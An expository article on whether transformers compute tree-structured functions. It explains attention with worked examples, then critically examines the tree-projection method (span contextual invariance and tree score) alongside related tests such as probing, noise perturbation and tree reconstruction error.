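# Whether transformers compute tree-structured functions, and what their attention patterns show about it

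## Two meanings of "tree-structured" in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually of text, by moving information between positions in the sequence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. Linguists commonly describe a sentence as a tree, in which words group into phrases, phrases group into larger phrases, and the meaning of each phrase comes from the meanings of its parts.

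A transformer can move information between any two words, so its design doesn't force it to follow such a tree. A trained transformer might still be tree-structured in one of two senses. A simpler network that builds up phrases along a tree might produce nearly the same vectors, or the information inside the transformer might travel between words along the branches of a tree. The first is a claim about what the network computes and the second is about how it routes information, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for the other.

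### How information moves inside a transformer

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 512 in the original model) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately.

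The attention part multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value goes to the token that issued the query. With the queries, keys and values of a whole sentence stacked into tables Q, K and V, the formula is

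Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, and d is the length of a key. Without the division by √d, the products would grow with d, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would stall learning. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so each row becomes a set of positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the attention weights, and the full table of them for one input is the attention pattern.

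A small calculation shows the steps for *red apples are delicious*, an example sentence from *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). Suppose each key has four numbers, so √d = 2, and the first row below gives the dot products of the query for *apples* with the keys.

| | red | apples | are | delicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
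| Dot product with the query of *apples* | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Divided by 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| e to that power | 7.389 | 2.718 | 1.000 | 0.368 |
| Attention weight | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Value vector | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 10) |
| Weight × value | (0.644, 0) | (0, 0.237) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.320) |

The last row adds up to (0.644, 0.557), which is what *apples* receives. *Delicious* has the smallest weight of the four, but it contributes more to the second number than *apples* itself because its value vector is ten times as long. *Are* has almost three times the weight of *delicious* and contributes nothing. So an attention pattern alone does not show how much information moved.

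Models that generate text from left to right set the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. With this mask, *apples* would draw only on *red* (0.731) and itself (0.269).

A layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. The original model had eight per layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes heads as moving information between tokens, and treats the choice of which tokens to read from as separable from what is moved. Queries and keys determine which tokens a head reads from. The value matrix, together with an output matrix applied after the averaging, determines what the head reads from those tokens and how it writes the result at the destination.

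The feed-forward part multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, sets the negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It does the same computation at every position and takes no input from other positions. Information therefore moves between tokens only through attention, but much of the processing of that information happens in the feed-forward part, which attention patterns cannot show.

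Both parts add their output to the token's vector instead of overwriting it, and Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. Information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, which complicates tracing routes. After the first layer, the vector at *apples* may also hold information about *red*, so a second-layer head that attends only to *apples* can pick up information about both words.

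### A network that follows a tree

A binary tree over a sentence splits it in two, then splits each part in two, until only single words remain. A four-word sentence has five such trees. For *red apples are delicious*, a grammar book would give ((red apples) (are delicious)). Any unbroken run of words is a span, and a span that forms a node of the tree is a constituent. In this tree, *red apples* is a constituent, but *apples are* is only a span.

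A recursive network computes a vector for every constituent, from the bottom of the tree upwards:

g(p) = h(g(left part of p), g(right part of p))

For a single word, g is the word's own vector. A single small neural network, h, combines vectors at every node. In the example, h combines the vectors of *red* and *apples*, then those of *are* and *delicious*, and finally combines the two results into a vector for the sentence.

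*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) uses networks of this family to classify the sentiment of film reviews. It illustrates the simplest version with the phrase *not very good*. The network joins the vectors of *very* and *good* end to end, multiplies the result by a matrix, and squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. This produces a vector for *very good* that has the same length as a word vector, so the network can repeat the step, with the same matrix, on *not* and *very good*. A separate parser, not the network, chooses the tree.

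The recursive network's vector for *red apples* cannot depend on the rest of the sentence, because the formula doesn't take the rest of the sentence as input. The phrase gets the same vector in *red apples are delicious* as in *the horse refused red apples*. Murty and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Richard Montague's 1970 account of compositional meaning, in which the meaning of an expression is a fixed function of the meanings of its two parts. This requires the contents of the expression to determine its meaning completely. Pronouns, idioms and ambiguous words regularly break this rule, so nobody should expect a good language model to match a recursive network exactly. The transformer architecture doesn't encourage such a match either, since information from *delicious* reached *apples* in a single step in the calculation above.

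### The functional claim and the topological claim

A transformer is functionally tree-structured if a recursive network, given a suitable tree for each sentence, can closely reproduce the transformer's vectors for the phrases in those trees. Murty and colleagues write the shortfall as a sum over all sentences S and all constituents p of each sentence's tree:

error = Σ d(g(p), v(p, S))

Here v(p, S) is the sum of the transformer's vectors for the words of p as they appear in S, and d is a distance, which the experiments define as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The error can be larger or smaller, so the claim is a matter of degree. g(p) is the same in every sentence but v(p, S) can vary, so the error can be small only if the transformer's vector for a phrase barely changes from one sentence to another. The test measures how much that vector changes.

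A transformer is topologically tree-structured if the routes by which attention moves information between tokens form a tree. In a clean case, the example sentence would take two layers. In the first, *apples* attends to *red* and *delicious* attends to *are*, so each phrase is combined separately. Information passes between the phrases only in the second layer, when *delicious* attends to *apples*, whose residual stream by then holds information from both words of *red apples*.

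Murty and colleagues draw this distinction. They call their method functional and say it does not depend on whether the attention patterns look like trees, because it approximates the transformer's vectors with a separate tree-structured network and never decodes a tree from attention. They also sort transformers by the four combinations of the two properties and hold that one combination cannot occur.

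The table above can illustrate how the two meanings differ. If the value vector of *delicious* is changed to (0, 0) and everything else is kept the same, the attention pattern doesn't change, and about 12 percent of the weight of *apples* still goes to words outside its phrase. But the head's output is now (0.644, 0.237). If the model had masked out *are* and *delicious*, the output would have been (0.731, 0.269), which points in the same direction and is only a little longer. So attention crosses the boundary of the phrase, but the outside words have no effect on the direction of the output. One head's output is not yet a phrase vector, but the same thing can happen throughout a network.

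### Which tree?

Both claims refer to "a tree" without specifying which one. There are at least three possibilities: the tree a grammar assigns to the sentence, the tree the task requires, and some tree the model has arrived at by itself.

*Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (2024) provides suggestive behavioural evidence for the grammar's tree. After seeing demonstrations, people and ChatGPT deleted strings of words from test sentences, and the researchers looked for the tree whose nodes best matched the deleted strings. For *John found the cat*, a tree that keeps *found the cat* together matched better than one that groups *John found*. Trees of this kind accounted for about 80 percent of the deletions for both humans and ChatGPT, and they resembled the linguists' trees. This is evidence that ChatGPT's answers respect constituents, but it bears only indirectly on either claim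 about a transformer because the experiment didn't examine vectors or attention.

*ListOps* (2018) is a dataset of nested operations on single digits, and the task determines most of each example's tree. In an expression like (MAX 3 (MIN 8 5) 4), the inner list evaluates to 5, and so does the whole expression. A recursive network that receives the correct trees should score close to 100 percent. Some of the tree is still a convention, because the reference trees combine the items of each list from left to right, but the maximum is the same in any order. A model could therefore group the items differently and still always get the right answer.

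A model's own tree can differ greatly from the grammar's. *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* (Williams, Drozdov and Bowman, 2017) examined two networks that learn to parse sentences and to interpret them using those parses, without ever seeing a correct parse. One network beat conventional tree-structured networks at classifying sentences. Yet its parses varied from one training run to the next, were shallower than those in the Penn Treebank (a standard collection of parsed English), and did not match any grammatical theory that the researchers knew of. That network was tree-structured by construction, but a test that compared its trees with the grammar's would have missed this.

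Murty and colleagues criticize earlier methods for needing the correct tree in advance. Searching over all trees avoids this problem, but the search will return a best tree for any model, even one that isn't tree-structured. A published result therefore needs to specify either which tree it tested or how much better than an arbitrary tree the best one must be.

### Test inputs and tools

Much of the evidence comes from artificial inputs, because it is hard to be sure of the right tree for an ordinary sentence. One kind is nested arithmetic, such as ((1 + 2) × (3 + 4)). The parentheses fix the tree, and the value of a constituent doesn't depend on its context, since (1 + 2) is 3 wherever it appears. The depth of an expression is its number of levels of nesting. Evaluating all the most deeply nested parts at once lowers the depth by one, so a layered network could solve the problem one level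 per pass. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) proves that a transformer can work this way on nested Boolean expressions, which combine the values true and false instead of numbers.

Another kind is the Dyck language, the set of correctly nested bracket strings with one or more types of bracket. The string `[()]` belongs to it and `([)]` does not. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines the depth at any point as the number of open brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so the depth along `[()]` runs 1, 2, 1, 0. The textbook way to process such strings is to put each open bracket on top of a stack and remove it when its partner arrives. The bracket on top determines the only closing bracket that may come next. A completed pair leaves nothing on the stack, so removing the `()` from `[()` doesn't change what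 may follow. In a transformer, the intuitive counterpart of the stack is a head that attends to the last unmatched open bracket.

Work on both claims often uses two tools. The first is a probe, a small model trained to predict some property, such as each word's part of speech, from another model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors hold information about the property, though Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that the original model may not use that information.

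Activation patching replaces an internal vector in a model's run on one input with the corresponding vector from a run on another input, and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of patching vectors from a run on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If patching a vector shifts the output from "Rome" towards "Paris", that vector carries information about the landmark.

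### Why the answer matters

The functional claim is relevant to compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, people can understand the sentence *Jack has more apples than Saturn has rings* even though hardly anyone has seen it before. Murty and colleagues, who give this example, expect a model to do badly when a phrase appears in a new context if the model's vector for that phrase depends heavily on the surrounding words.

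However, a model with internal structure may still answer poorly. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026), which used sentences generated from a transformational grammar, found that structural information emerged during training alongside success on complex reasoning tasks, but that the models' ability to compose new structures at test time remained limited after fine-tuning.

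Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, found a similar gap with pairs such as *new record* and *alleged thief*. A new record is a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. Probes could read the right inference from the models' vectors at well above chance in every model variant. Task scores were much less steady. On one test, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 fell from 78 to 18 out of 100 after training to follow instructions. The paper uses "functional" to describe performance on tasks, which is a different sense from Murty's.

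The topological claim matters for whether attention patterns can reveal the algorithm a transformer uses. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could make models more interpretable, and reported that many heads seemed to behave in ways related to sentence structure. However, one cannot always read a model's tree off its attention patterns. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can handle Dyck strings correctly even when the attention pattern of a single layer is close to random. Someone who looked for the nesting of the brackets in that layer's pattern would not find it, and would be wrong to conclude that the model had failed to track it.

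## Testing the function by comparing phrases in and out of context

If a transformer builds up phrases as a recursive network does, hiding the rest of the sentence should barely change its vector for a constituent. Murty and colleagues test this prediction with a method they call tree projection. It measures how much each span's vector changes when the model can't attend outside the span, then finds the binary tree whose span vectors change least. The method doesn't require training a recursive network.

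### The procedure

The transformer first processes the whole sentence S as usual. Adding up the final-layer vectors of the words in each span p gives v(p, S), the phrase vector in the error formula.

The transformer then processes the sentence again with a mask that cuts p off from its surroundings. From a chosen layer onwards, called the threshold layer, the words of p can attend only to tokens within p. In any earlier layers, they can still attend to the whole sentence. Murty and colleagues call this a T-shaped mask. The sum of the final vectors of the words of p is now the span's context-free representation, written ṽ(p). It is strictly context-free only when the threshold is 0, because only then does the mask apply in every layer.

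The span contextual invariance (SCI) of p is the distance between the two vectors:

SCI(S, p) = 1 − cos(v(p, S), ṽ(p))

The SCI is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The name is confusing, because a *low* SCI means the phrase is *more* invariant. The cosine ignores the vectors' lengths, so averaging the word vectors instead of adding them would give the same result.

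A sentence of n words has n(n + 1)/2 spans, so a four-word sentence has 10 and a twenty-word sentence has 210. The SCI value of each span goes into a table called a chart. The total SCI of a tree is the sum of the chart entries for all its nodes, including the single words. The tree projection is the tree with the lowest total.

A twenty-word sentence has about 1.8 billion binary trees, so checking them one at a time is impractical. But because the total is a sum over spans, a standard parsing algorithm can find the exact minimum. It works out the best tree for every two-word span, then every three-word span, and so on, reusing the earlier results. The work grows with the cube of the sentence length.

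For their experiments, Murty and colleagues used a greedy top-down search, which takes less computation. It tries every way of splitting the sentence in two and keeps the split whose parts have the lowest combined SCI, then repeats this within each part until only single words remain. This search doesn't always find the tree with the lowest total SCI.

Because some tree always comes out lowest, the tree score compares the winner with the alternatives:

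tree score = (average total SCI over all binary trees) − (total SCI of the tree projection)

The published score is the mean of this difference over all the sentences in a dataset.

### A worked example

The chart below gives invented SCI values for spans of *red apples are delicious*. The row shows the span's first word and the column shows its length, so 0.40 is the value for *apples are*.

| First word of the span | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
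|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| apples | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |
| are | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
| delicious | 0.15 | | | |

The whole sentence has an SCI of 0 because there is nothing outside it to hide. The SCIs of the four single words add up to 0.90. Every tree contains those four words and the whole sentence, so only the two nodes in between can change a tree's total.

| Tree | SCI of the two nodes in between | Total SCI |
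|---|---|---|
| ((red apples) (are delicious)) | 0.05 + 0.10 | 1.05 |
| (((red apples) are) delicious) | 0.05 + 0.35 | 1.30 |
| ((red (apples are)) delicious) | 0.40 + 0.35 | 1.65 |
| (red ((apples are) delicious)) | 0.40 + 0.30 | 1.60 |
| (red (apples (are delicious))) | 0.10 + 0.30 | 1.30 |

The tree projection is ((red apples) (are delicious)), which is also the grammar-book tree. The average of the five totals is 1.38, so the tree score is 1.38 − 1.05 = 0.33.

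The greedy search finds the same tree. Splitting after *red* gives a total of 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, splitting after *apples* gives 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, and splitting after *are* gives 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50. The search picks the split after *apples* because it has the lowest total, and each half can then be divided in only one way.

The published algorithm gives a different score because it samples one random split at each node instead of averaging over whole trees. It then records how much worse that split is than the chosen one. In this example, the random split at the top is worse by 0.45, 0 or 0.35, with equal probability, and the lower nodes contribute nothing. The average score is about 0.27, compared with 0.33 from the formula. Two people could therefore report different "tree scores" for the same model, so they should say which calculation they used.

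Small changes in SCI can make the greedy search choose a worse tree. Suppose that *delicious* had an SCI of 0.02 and *red apples are* had an SCI of 0.12, with everything else unchanged. Splitting after *are* would now give a sum of 0.14, slightly less than the 0.15 for splitting after *apples*, so the search would return (((red apples) are) delicious). That tree has a total of 0.94, while the grammar-book tree has a lower total of 0.92. The single words cancel out in a comparison of whole trees, but they affect the greedy search because it compares a single word on one side of a split with a longer span on the other.

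### What a low total proves

SCI involves no recursive network, so it takes a theorem to connect it with the functional claim. Murty and colleagues prove that

lowest error of any recursive network, with any trees ≤ Σ (lowest total SCI for S), summed over all sentences S

The proof uses a recursive network that outputs exactly ṽ(p) for every span p in the dataset. Its error on a span is the distance between ṽ(p) and v(p, S), which is the SCI by definition, so its error on a tree is the tree's total SCI. The best possible recursive network does at least as well. Choosing the tree with the lowest total SCI for each sentence then gives the inequality.

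The proof's weakness is that it allows the network as many parameters as it needs to output the right vector for every span in the dataset. Such a network can memorize a vector for each phrase. The theorem doesn't require the vector for *red apples* to have any systematic relation to the vectors for *red*, *apples* or *green apples*.

A transformer might represent the idiom *kicked the bucket* with a vector that means "died" and stays the same in every sentence. The phrase's SCI would then be close to 0, even though its meaning doesn't come from its parts. A low SCI therefore shows that a phrase's vector doesn't depend on its context, but not that the model has a simple rule for combining parts, which would help it with phrases it has never seen. Finding such a rule would require fitting a network of limited size to combine the parts, then testing it on phrases left out of the fitting.

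A high SCI isn't conclusive either, because the theorem only gives an upper limit on the error. Suppose a phrase has the same vector in every sentence, but the mask disturbs the model because it wasn't trained with one. The context-free vector will then differ from that one, and the SCI will be high. A recursive network could still fit the phrase perfectly by outputting the vector it has in real sentences.

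Murty and colleagues deal with this case by assuming that each span's context-free vector has the smallest possible total distance to the span's vectors in actual sentences. With cosine distance, the context-free vector must then point in the average direction of the others. If the assumption holds, the inequality becomes an equality and the tree projection is the best possible tree. They checked the assumption on randomly sampled spans by measuring how far the context-free vector was from the vector that minimizes the total distance. This gap eventually fell below 0.05 on two of their three datasets. It did not on M-PCFGSET, a dataset of nested list operations, so SCI and the true error are less closely linked there.

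The proof requires ṽ(p) to be one fixed vector for each phrase. When the threshold layer is above 0, the lower layers have already mixed in information from the rest of the sentence, so the "context-free" vector can change from one sentence to the next. A recursive network can't reproduce a vector that changes in this way, so the theorem covers only the strict version of the test, where the threshold is 0.

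Context-dependence also may not count against a model at all. Dhar and colleagues point out that building meaning strictly from immediate parts, which they call localism, is only one form of compositionality. Under weaker definitions, the rule of combination may draw on the wider sentence. They therefore see a test for localism as a test of "a specific implementation strategy" and not of compositionality as such. This doesn't affect SCI as a test of the functional claim, because the recursive network in that claim is local by definition. But a high SCI doesn't show that a model fails to compose meanings.

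### Why the score needs a comparison

The total SCI isn't enough. Suppose an encoder, the part of a model that turns the input into vectors, ignores context, so that every word attends only to itself. Hiding the other words then changes nothing, so every span has an SCI of 0 and every tree has a total of 0. A recursive network could match this encoder perfectly just by adding vectors along any tree.

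The encoder fits perfectly under the error formula, but it has no preference for any particular tree, so calling it tree-structured would be misleading. Its tree score is correctly 0, because the score is the difference between the average total and the lowest total, and both are 0. Murty and colleagues give the same reason for comparing against an average, although they describe such encoders as having *high* SCI scores, when the scores are zero under their own definition.

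The tree score has the opposite weakness, since it measures only the gap between trees. If every value in the worked example doubled, the tree score would double to 0.66, and the model would look more tree-like. But the total SCI of the best tree would also double, from 1.05 to 2.10, which would weaken the guarantee on how well a recursive network fits. The functional claim that interests most people requires both that one tree stands out from the others (a high tree score) and that a recursive network fits well (a low total SCI), so a report should give both numbers.

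Both numbers are also sums over spans, with no adjustment for sentence length. Longer sentences have more nodes, so their scores will tend to be larger for that reason alone. Comparing models on the same sentences is safer than comparing scores across datasets.

### Transformers trained from scratch

Murty and colleagues applied the test to small transformers they trained on three datasets for compositional generalization. COGS contains sentences generated from a grammar, and the model must turn each one into a logical formula. For *A cookie was blessed*, the formula states that something is a cookie and that it is the thing blessed. GeoQuery contains questions about US geography, such as *Which state has the lowest population density?*, which the model must translate into database queries. GeoQuery has only 434 training examples, compared with 24,115 for COGS.

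The third dataset, M-PCFGSET, is a modified version of an older one. Each input is a set of nested instructions for copying, reversing or interleaving lists, and the model has to produce the final list. The researchers removed the commas that separated the lists, so the model had to work out the grouping. They gave every list exactly two elements so that only one grouping was possible. They also replaced the operations that throw a list away, reasoning that this almost never happens to phrases in ordinary language.

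Each model had an encoder of 2, 4 or 6 layers, followed by a decoder that writes the output. The decoder always had two layers, so that the encoder, the part under test, would do most of the processing of the sentence. The 6-layer model trained on the small GeoQuery dataset overfitted and failed to generalize, so it was dropped, leaving eight encoders.

Seven of the eight encoders had a higher tree score at the end of training than at the beginning. The exception was the 4-layer encoder on GeoQuery. The training objective did not require tree structure, so this is good evidence that learning a task of this kind tends to make some groups of words more independent of context than others.

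Whether the resulting trees match the correct ones is a separate question, usually measured by bracketing F1. This score combines the share of a tree's spans that appear in the correct tree with the share of the correct tree's spans that appear in it. In the worked example, the tree projection has two spans besides the single words and the whole sentence. The tree (red (apples (are delicious))) shares one of them, so its F1 against the tree projection would be 50.

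This last tree is right-branching, meaning it always splits off the first word. Much of English syntax has this shape, so a right-branching tree is a hard baseline to beat, even though building it requires no knowledge of the sentence. For each dataset, Murty and colleagues picked the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) with the best F1 on the training sentences, then scored it on other sentences of the same kind.

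| Source of the trees | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projection | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Right-branching | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Left-branching | 30.2 | 17.9 | 26.0 |
| Random | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |

These results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests with the phrase "in some cases unsupervisedly recovering the same trees as supervised parsers". On COGS, the tree projection beat the right-branching baseline by 0.4 points. It scored below that baseline by 11.6 points on M-PCFGSET and by 21.7 points on GeoQuery, where it was only 7 points better than random trees.

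More impressively, F1 rose during training on COGS and M-PCFGSET for encoders of every depth. For comparison, the researchers trained a probe to write out the correct tree from the encoder's vectors. The probe's F1 levelled off early, after about 4,000 training steps on COGS and 50,000 on M-PCFGSET, while the F1 of the tree projections kept improving. On M-PCFGSET, the projections scored higher than the probe, even though the probe was trained on correct trees.

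Murty and colleagues conclude that probing is less effective at finding latent trees. The result could also mean that the two methods measure different things. The vectors could hold enough information to reconstruct the tree quite early, and the model might then take much longer to make each phrase's vector depend less on the words outside it.

### Checking the trees with noise

The mask creates an artificial situation, so Murty and colleagues also checked their result without it. They added a little random noise to one word's input vector and measured how far another word's final vector moved. If the trees are meaningful, a word's final vector should move more when the noise is added to a word in the same constituent than when it is added to a word outside it.

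For *red apples are delicious*, the test compares how noise on *red* and noise on *are* affect *apples*. Both words are one position from *apples*, so distance can't explain a difference. The researchers sampled 500 inputs from each dataset. In six of the eight models, noise inside the constituent had a significantly larger effect than noise outside it. When they took constituents from random trees instead, the two effects were similar.

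This supports the claim that the trees reflect real dependencies within most of the encoders. The evidence isn't fully independent, because the search for a tree already looks for spans that are insensitive to their surroundings. But the search measured how blocking attention affects whole phrases, while the noise test doesn't block attention and measures single words, so a pattern caused only by the mask probably wouldn't appear in both. The test doesn't show how the parts combine, so the problem with memorized phrases remains.

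### Does the score predict generalization?

To test whether more tree-like models generalize better, Murty and colleagues trained the 4-layer model on COGS and on GeoQuery, five times each from different random starting points. At regular checkpoints, they measured the model's accuracy on ordinary held-out examples and on a test set of new combinations. They then calculated how well different measures ranked the checkpoints by accuracy on the new combinations.

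Both the tree score and F1 ranked the checkpoints better than ordinary accuracy did on both datasets. The comparison left out M-PCFGSET because ordinary accuracy already predicted generalization perfectly there. The paper recommends choosing the checkpoint with the highest tree score among those with similar ordinary accuracy.

The advice is reasonable, but the evidence for a causal link is thin. Many of the checkpoints come from the same few training runs, and most measures improve during training. If ordinary accuracy reaches its ceiling early, it can't distinguish later checkpoints, and almost any measure that keeps rising will appear to predict generalization better. A stronger test would compare separate models after the same amount of training.

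A follow-up, *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, came close to doing so. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained language models with between 2 and 10 layers on tasks such as turning statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules equally well: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main verb's auxiliary. Only the second rule works for a sentence like *My walrus who doesn't sing does move*, where the right question begins with *does*, not *doesn't*. Models of intermediate depth were the most likely to learn the second rule, often long after they had mastered the training examples.

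The tree score was highest at the depth that generalized best. F1 did not separate the models this way, because all of them, including those that failed to generalize, ended up with trees close to the correct ones and at least matched the right-branching baseline. The successful models differed in how strongly each followed its tree. This is the best evidence that the tree score measures something useful, but the published comparison covers three depths on each of two tasks, and other differences between shallow and deep models could explain the result.

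In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on five tasks of this sort with several training objectives. Only language modeling, in which the model predicts every next word, consistently led the transformers to learn the rule based on sentence structure. The tree score rose under language modeling, as the earlier work would suggest. But a sequence-to-sequence model, trained only to produce the output sentence, generalized with high accuracy even though its tree score stayed low, so a low score doesn't rule out good generalization.

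### Choosing the threshold layer

Murty and colleagues present their method as unsupervised, and its chart, search and score use no correct trees. But for the encoders in the main experiments, they chose the threshold layer by its F1 against the correct trees, and they report that tuning this layer often gave significantly better parses.

This is a modest amount of tuning, since an encoder with at most six layers offers few thresholds to choose from, but it matters for close results. The tree projection beat the right-branching baseline by 0.4 points on COGS after the researchers had used correct trees to select both the threshold and the checkpoint. The baseline involved no selection, so it would be fairer to call that result a tie. The large deficits on the other datasets are more reliable, because tuning could only have made them smaller.

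The threshold also affects the tree score. If it is so high that the mask never applies, the two vectors for each span are identical, so every SCI and the tree score are 0. With a threshold of 0, the mask has its full effect. Two models with different thresholds have therefore been tested differently, and comparing their scores doesn't mean much.

Choosing a threshold is especially hard when nobody knows the correct tree, because there is nothing to tune it against. The method should be most useful in that case. A tester can then use a threshold of 0, which also keeps the theorem valid. Reporting the results for every threshold would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

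### Models that learn by filling in words

In the main experiments, the encoders learned from the correct output for each sentence. On COGS and GeoQuery, that output was a logical form, which already specifies much of the sentence's structure. Large language models learn mostly from plain text, so it matters whether trees still emerge without logical forms. To test this, Murty and colleagues hid 15 percent of the words in each COGS and GeoQuery sentence and trained the encoder to fill them in.

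F1 didn't improve over training for any of the five models, and the tree score rose for only some of them. The text of the paper lists these as all the GeoQuery models and the 2-layer COGS model, but according to a figure caption there were only two. The researchers rightly limit their conclusion to small amounts of data, since a few hundred questions about geography are very little to learn English from.

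Models with far more training do better on a similar test. Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) had already applied representational invariance, an idea from neuroscience, to pretrained language models by altering the input and observing which representations changed. *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency* (Li and Lu, 2023) used the idea to extract trees from BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used models trained to fill in hidden words.

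Their method combines three tests modelled on those linguists use to identify constituents. The first replaces everything outside the span with mask tokens and measures how much the span's vectors change, which is very close to SCI. The second replaces the span itself with a single mask token and measures how much the vectors of the surrounding words change. The third moves the span to the beginning or end of the sentence. An exact search then finds the tree with the lowest total distortion.

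On the Penn Treebank, the trees had an F1 of 46.7 to 49.0, depending on the model, compared with 39.8 for right-branching trees. Leaving out the alteration that resembles SCI lowered F1 by 2.0 to 6.2 points, so it contributed something the others did not. With multilingual BERT, the method scored between 39.1 and 53.3 on eight other languages.

The method did better than right-branching trees on some types of phrase and worse on others. With the smaller BERT model, it found 65 percent of noun phrases, compared with 25 percent for right-branching trees, and 74 percent of prepositional phrases, compared with 42 percent. But it found only 39 percent of verb phrases, compared with 72 percent. Li and Lu say the method does well on noun and prepositional phrases because the meaning of these phrases usually doesn't depend on context. The meaning of a verb phrase may well depend more on its subject.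 If so, a test based on independence from context will systematically miss some real constituents.

These results don't establish the functional claim for BERT, because F1 measures agreement with the grammar's tree, not how well a recursive network would fit. Li and Lu were trying to build a parser rather than test that claim, and they chose the layer by its parsing performance on sentences with known trees, much as Murty and colleagues chose the threshold.

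Li and Lu also found that longer spans had lower distortion whether or not they were constituents, because hiding the context of a long span removes less information. They corrected for this by scaling the scores so that each span is compared only with others of the same length. Murty and colleagues don't make this correction, which gives an advantage to trees that split off one word at a time, since these contain more long spans than balanced trees do. SCI uses a different distance measure, so the effect may be smaller, but anyone using SCI should check for it by plotting SCI against span length.

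### Models that read from left to right

The method has a more serious problem with most large language models, because they can attend only to earlier words. If a span starts with the first word of a sentence, every word outside it comes later and cannot influence it. Hiding those words makes no difference, so the span's SCI is always exactly 0.

In the worked example, this would change the values for *red*, *red apples* and *red apples are* to 0. The total for (((red apples) are) delicious) would fall to 0.60, the sum for the single words, and no tree can have a lower total. For any sentence and any left-to-right model, the tree that adds one word at a time from the left has the lowest total or ties for it, so an exact search will return this tree whatever the model has learned. The answer is correct in a sense, since a left-to-right model represents each beginning of a sentence independently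 of what follows, but it isn't informative.

The greedy search can avoid this outcome. With the changed values, splitting after *red* scores 0.30, after *apples* 0.10 and after *are* 0.15. The search picks the lowest score, so it still finds ((red apples) (are delicious)). It compares only the parts on either side of a split and never adds up the scores for the whole tree. A search that did find the tree with the lowest total would give a worse answer. Since the theorem is about the lowest total, it no longer explains why the greedy tree should be the right one.

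*Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024) describes analyses based on chart parsing as showing how representations become "somewhat tree-structured" during training, but notes that transformers still appear to struggle with kinds of structural generalization that people find easy. In *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, Nandi, Manning and Murty (2024) used context independence as a training goal, training language models to make constituents independent of their context. To test an existing left-to-right model, one can leave out spans that start with the first word and compare constituents with other spans of the same length from later in the sentence.

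## Testing the function against a tree proposed in advance

Tree projection searches for a tree, but this search has problems in models that read from left to right. Often the analyst already has a tree, from brackets or a parser. The analyst can then test whether the model follows that tree, even in left-to-right models, by fitting a tree-based formula to the model's vectors, training a probe to read subexpressions out of them, or swapping a subexpression's vector between two inputs. Fitting gives the weakest evidence and swapping the strongest.

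### Fitting a rule of composition

The most direct approach is to build the recursive network and see how well it fits. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, calls the remaining misfit the tree reconstruction error (TRE). The tester chooses a distance d and a rule ∗ for combining two vectors, such as addition. Each word gets an adjustable vector, and the network g combines these vectors up the given tree, applying ∗ at every node. An optimizer then adjusts the word vectors to bring g as close as possible to the model's own vectors v. The TRE is the average distance that remains over the n inputs:

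TRE = (1/n) Σ d(v(x), g(x))

Suppose a model represents each of four phrases by a single number, and the rule is addition.

| | apples | pears |
|---|---|---|
| red | 3 | 5 |
| green | 4 | 6 |

The values 1 for *red*, 2 for *green*, 2 for *apples* and 4 for *pears* fit perfectly, so the TRE is 0. If the model's number for *green pears* were 10, no word values would fit all four phrases. The smallest possible total error would be 4, giving a TRE of 1.

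Andreas tried this on two-word phrases, using addition and vectors learned from 250 million words of text. *Application form* and *polo shirt* had some of the lowest errors, while *lip service* and *nest egg* had some of the highest. Across a set of compound nouns, the error correlated with people's ratings of how much of the meaning comes from the parts at −0.34, which is in the expected direction but fairly weak.

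A low TRE is weak evidence of tree structure unless the rule is simple. Andreas proves that if every input has its own tree, some rule always gives a TRE of 0, because the rule can look up the right vector for each pair of parts. The theorem behind tree projection has the same weakness. With TRE, the tester can avoid it by restricting the rule before fitting.

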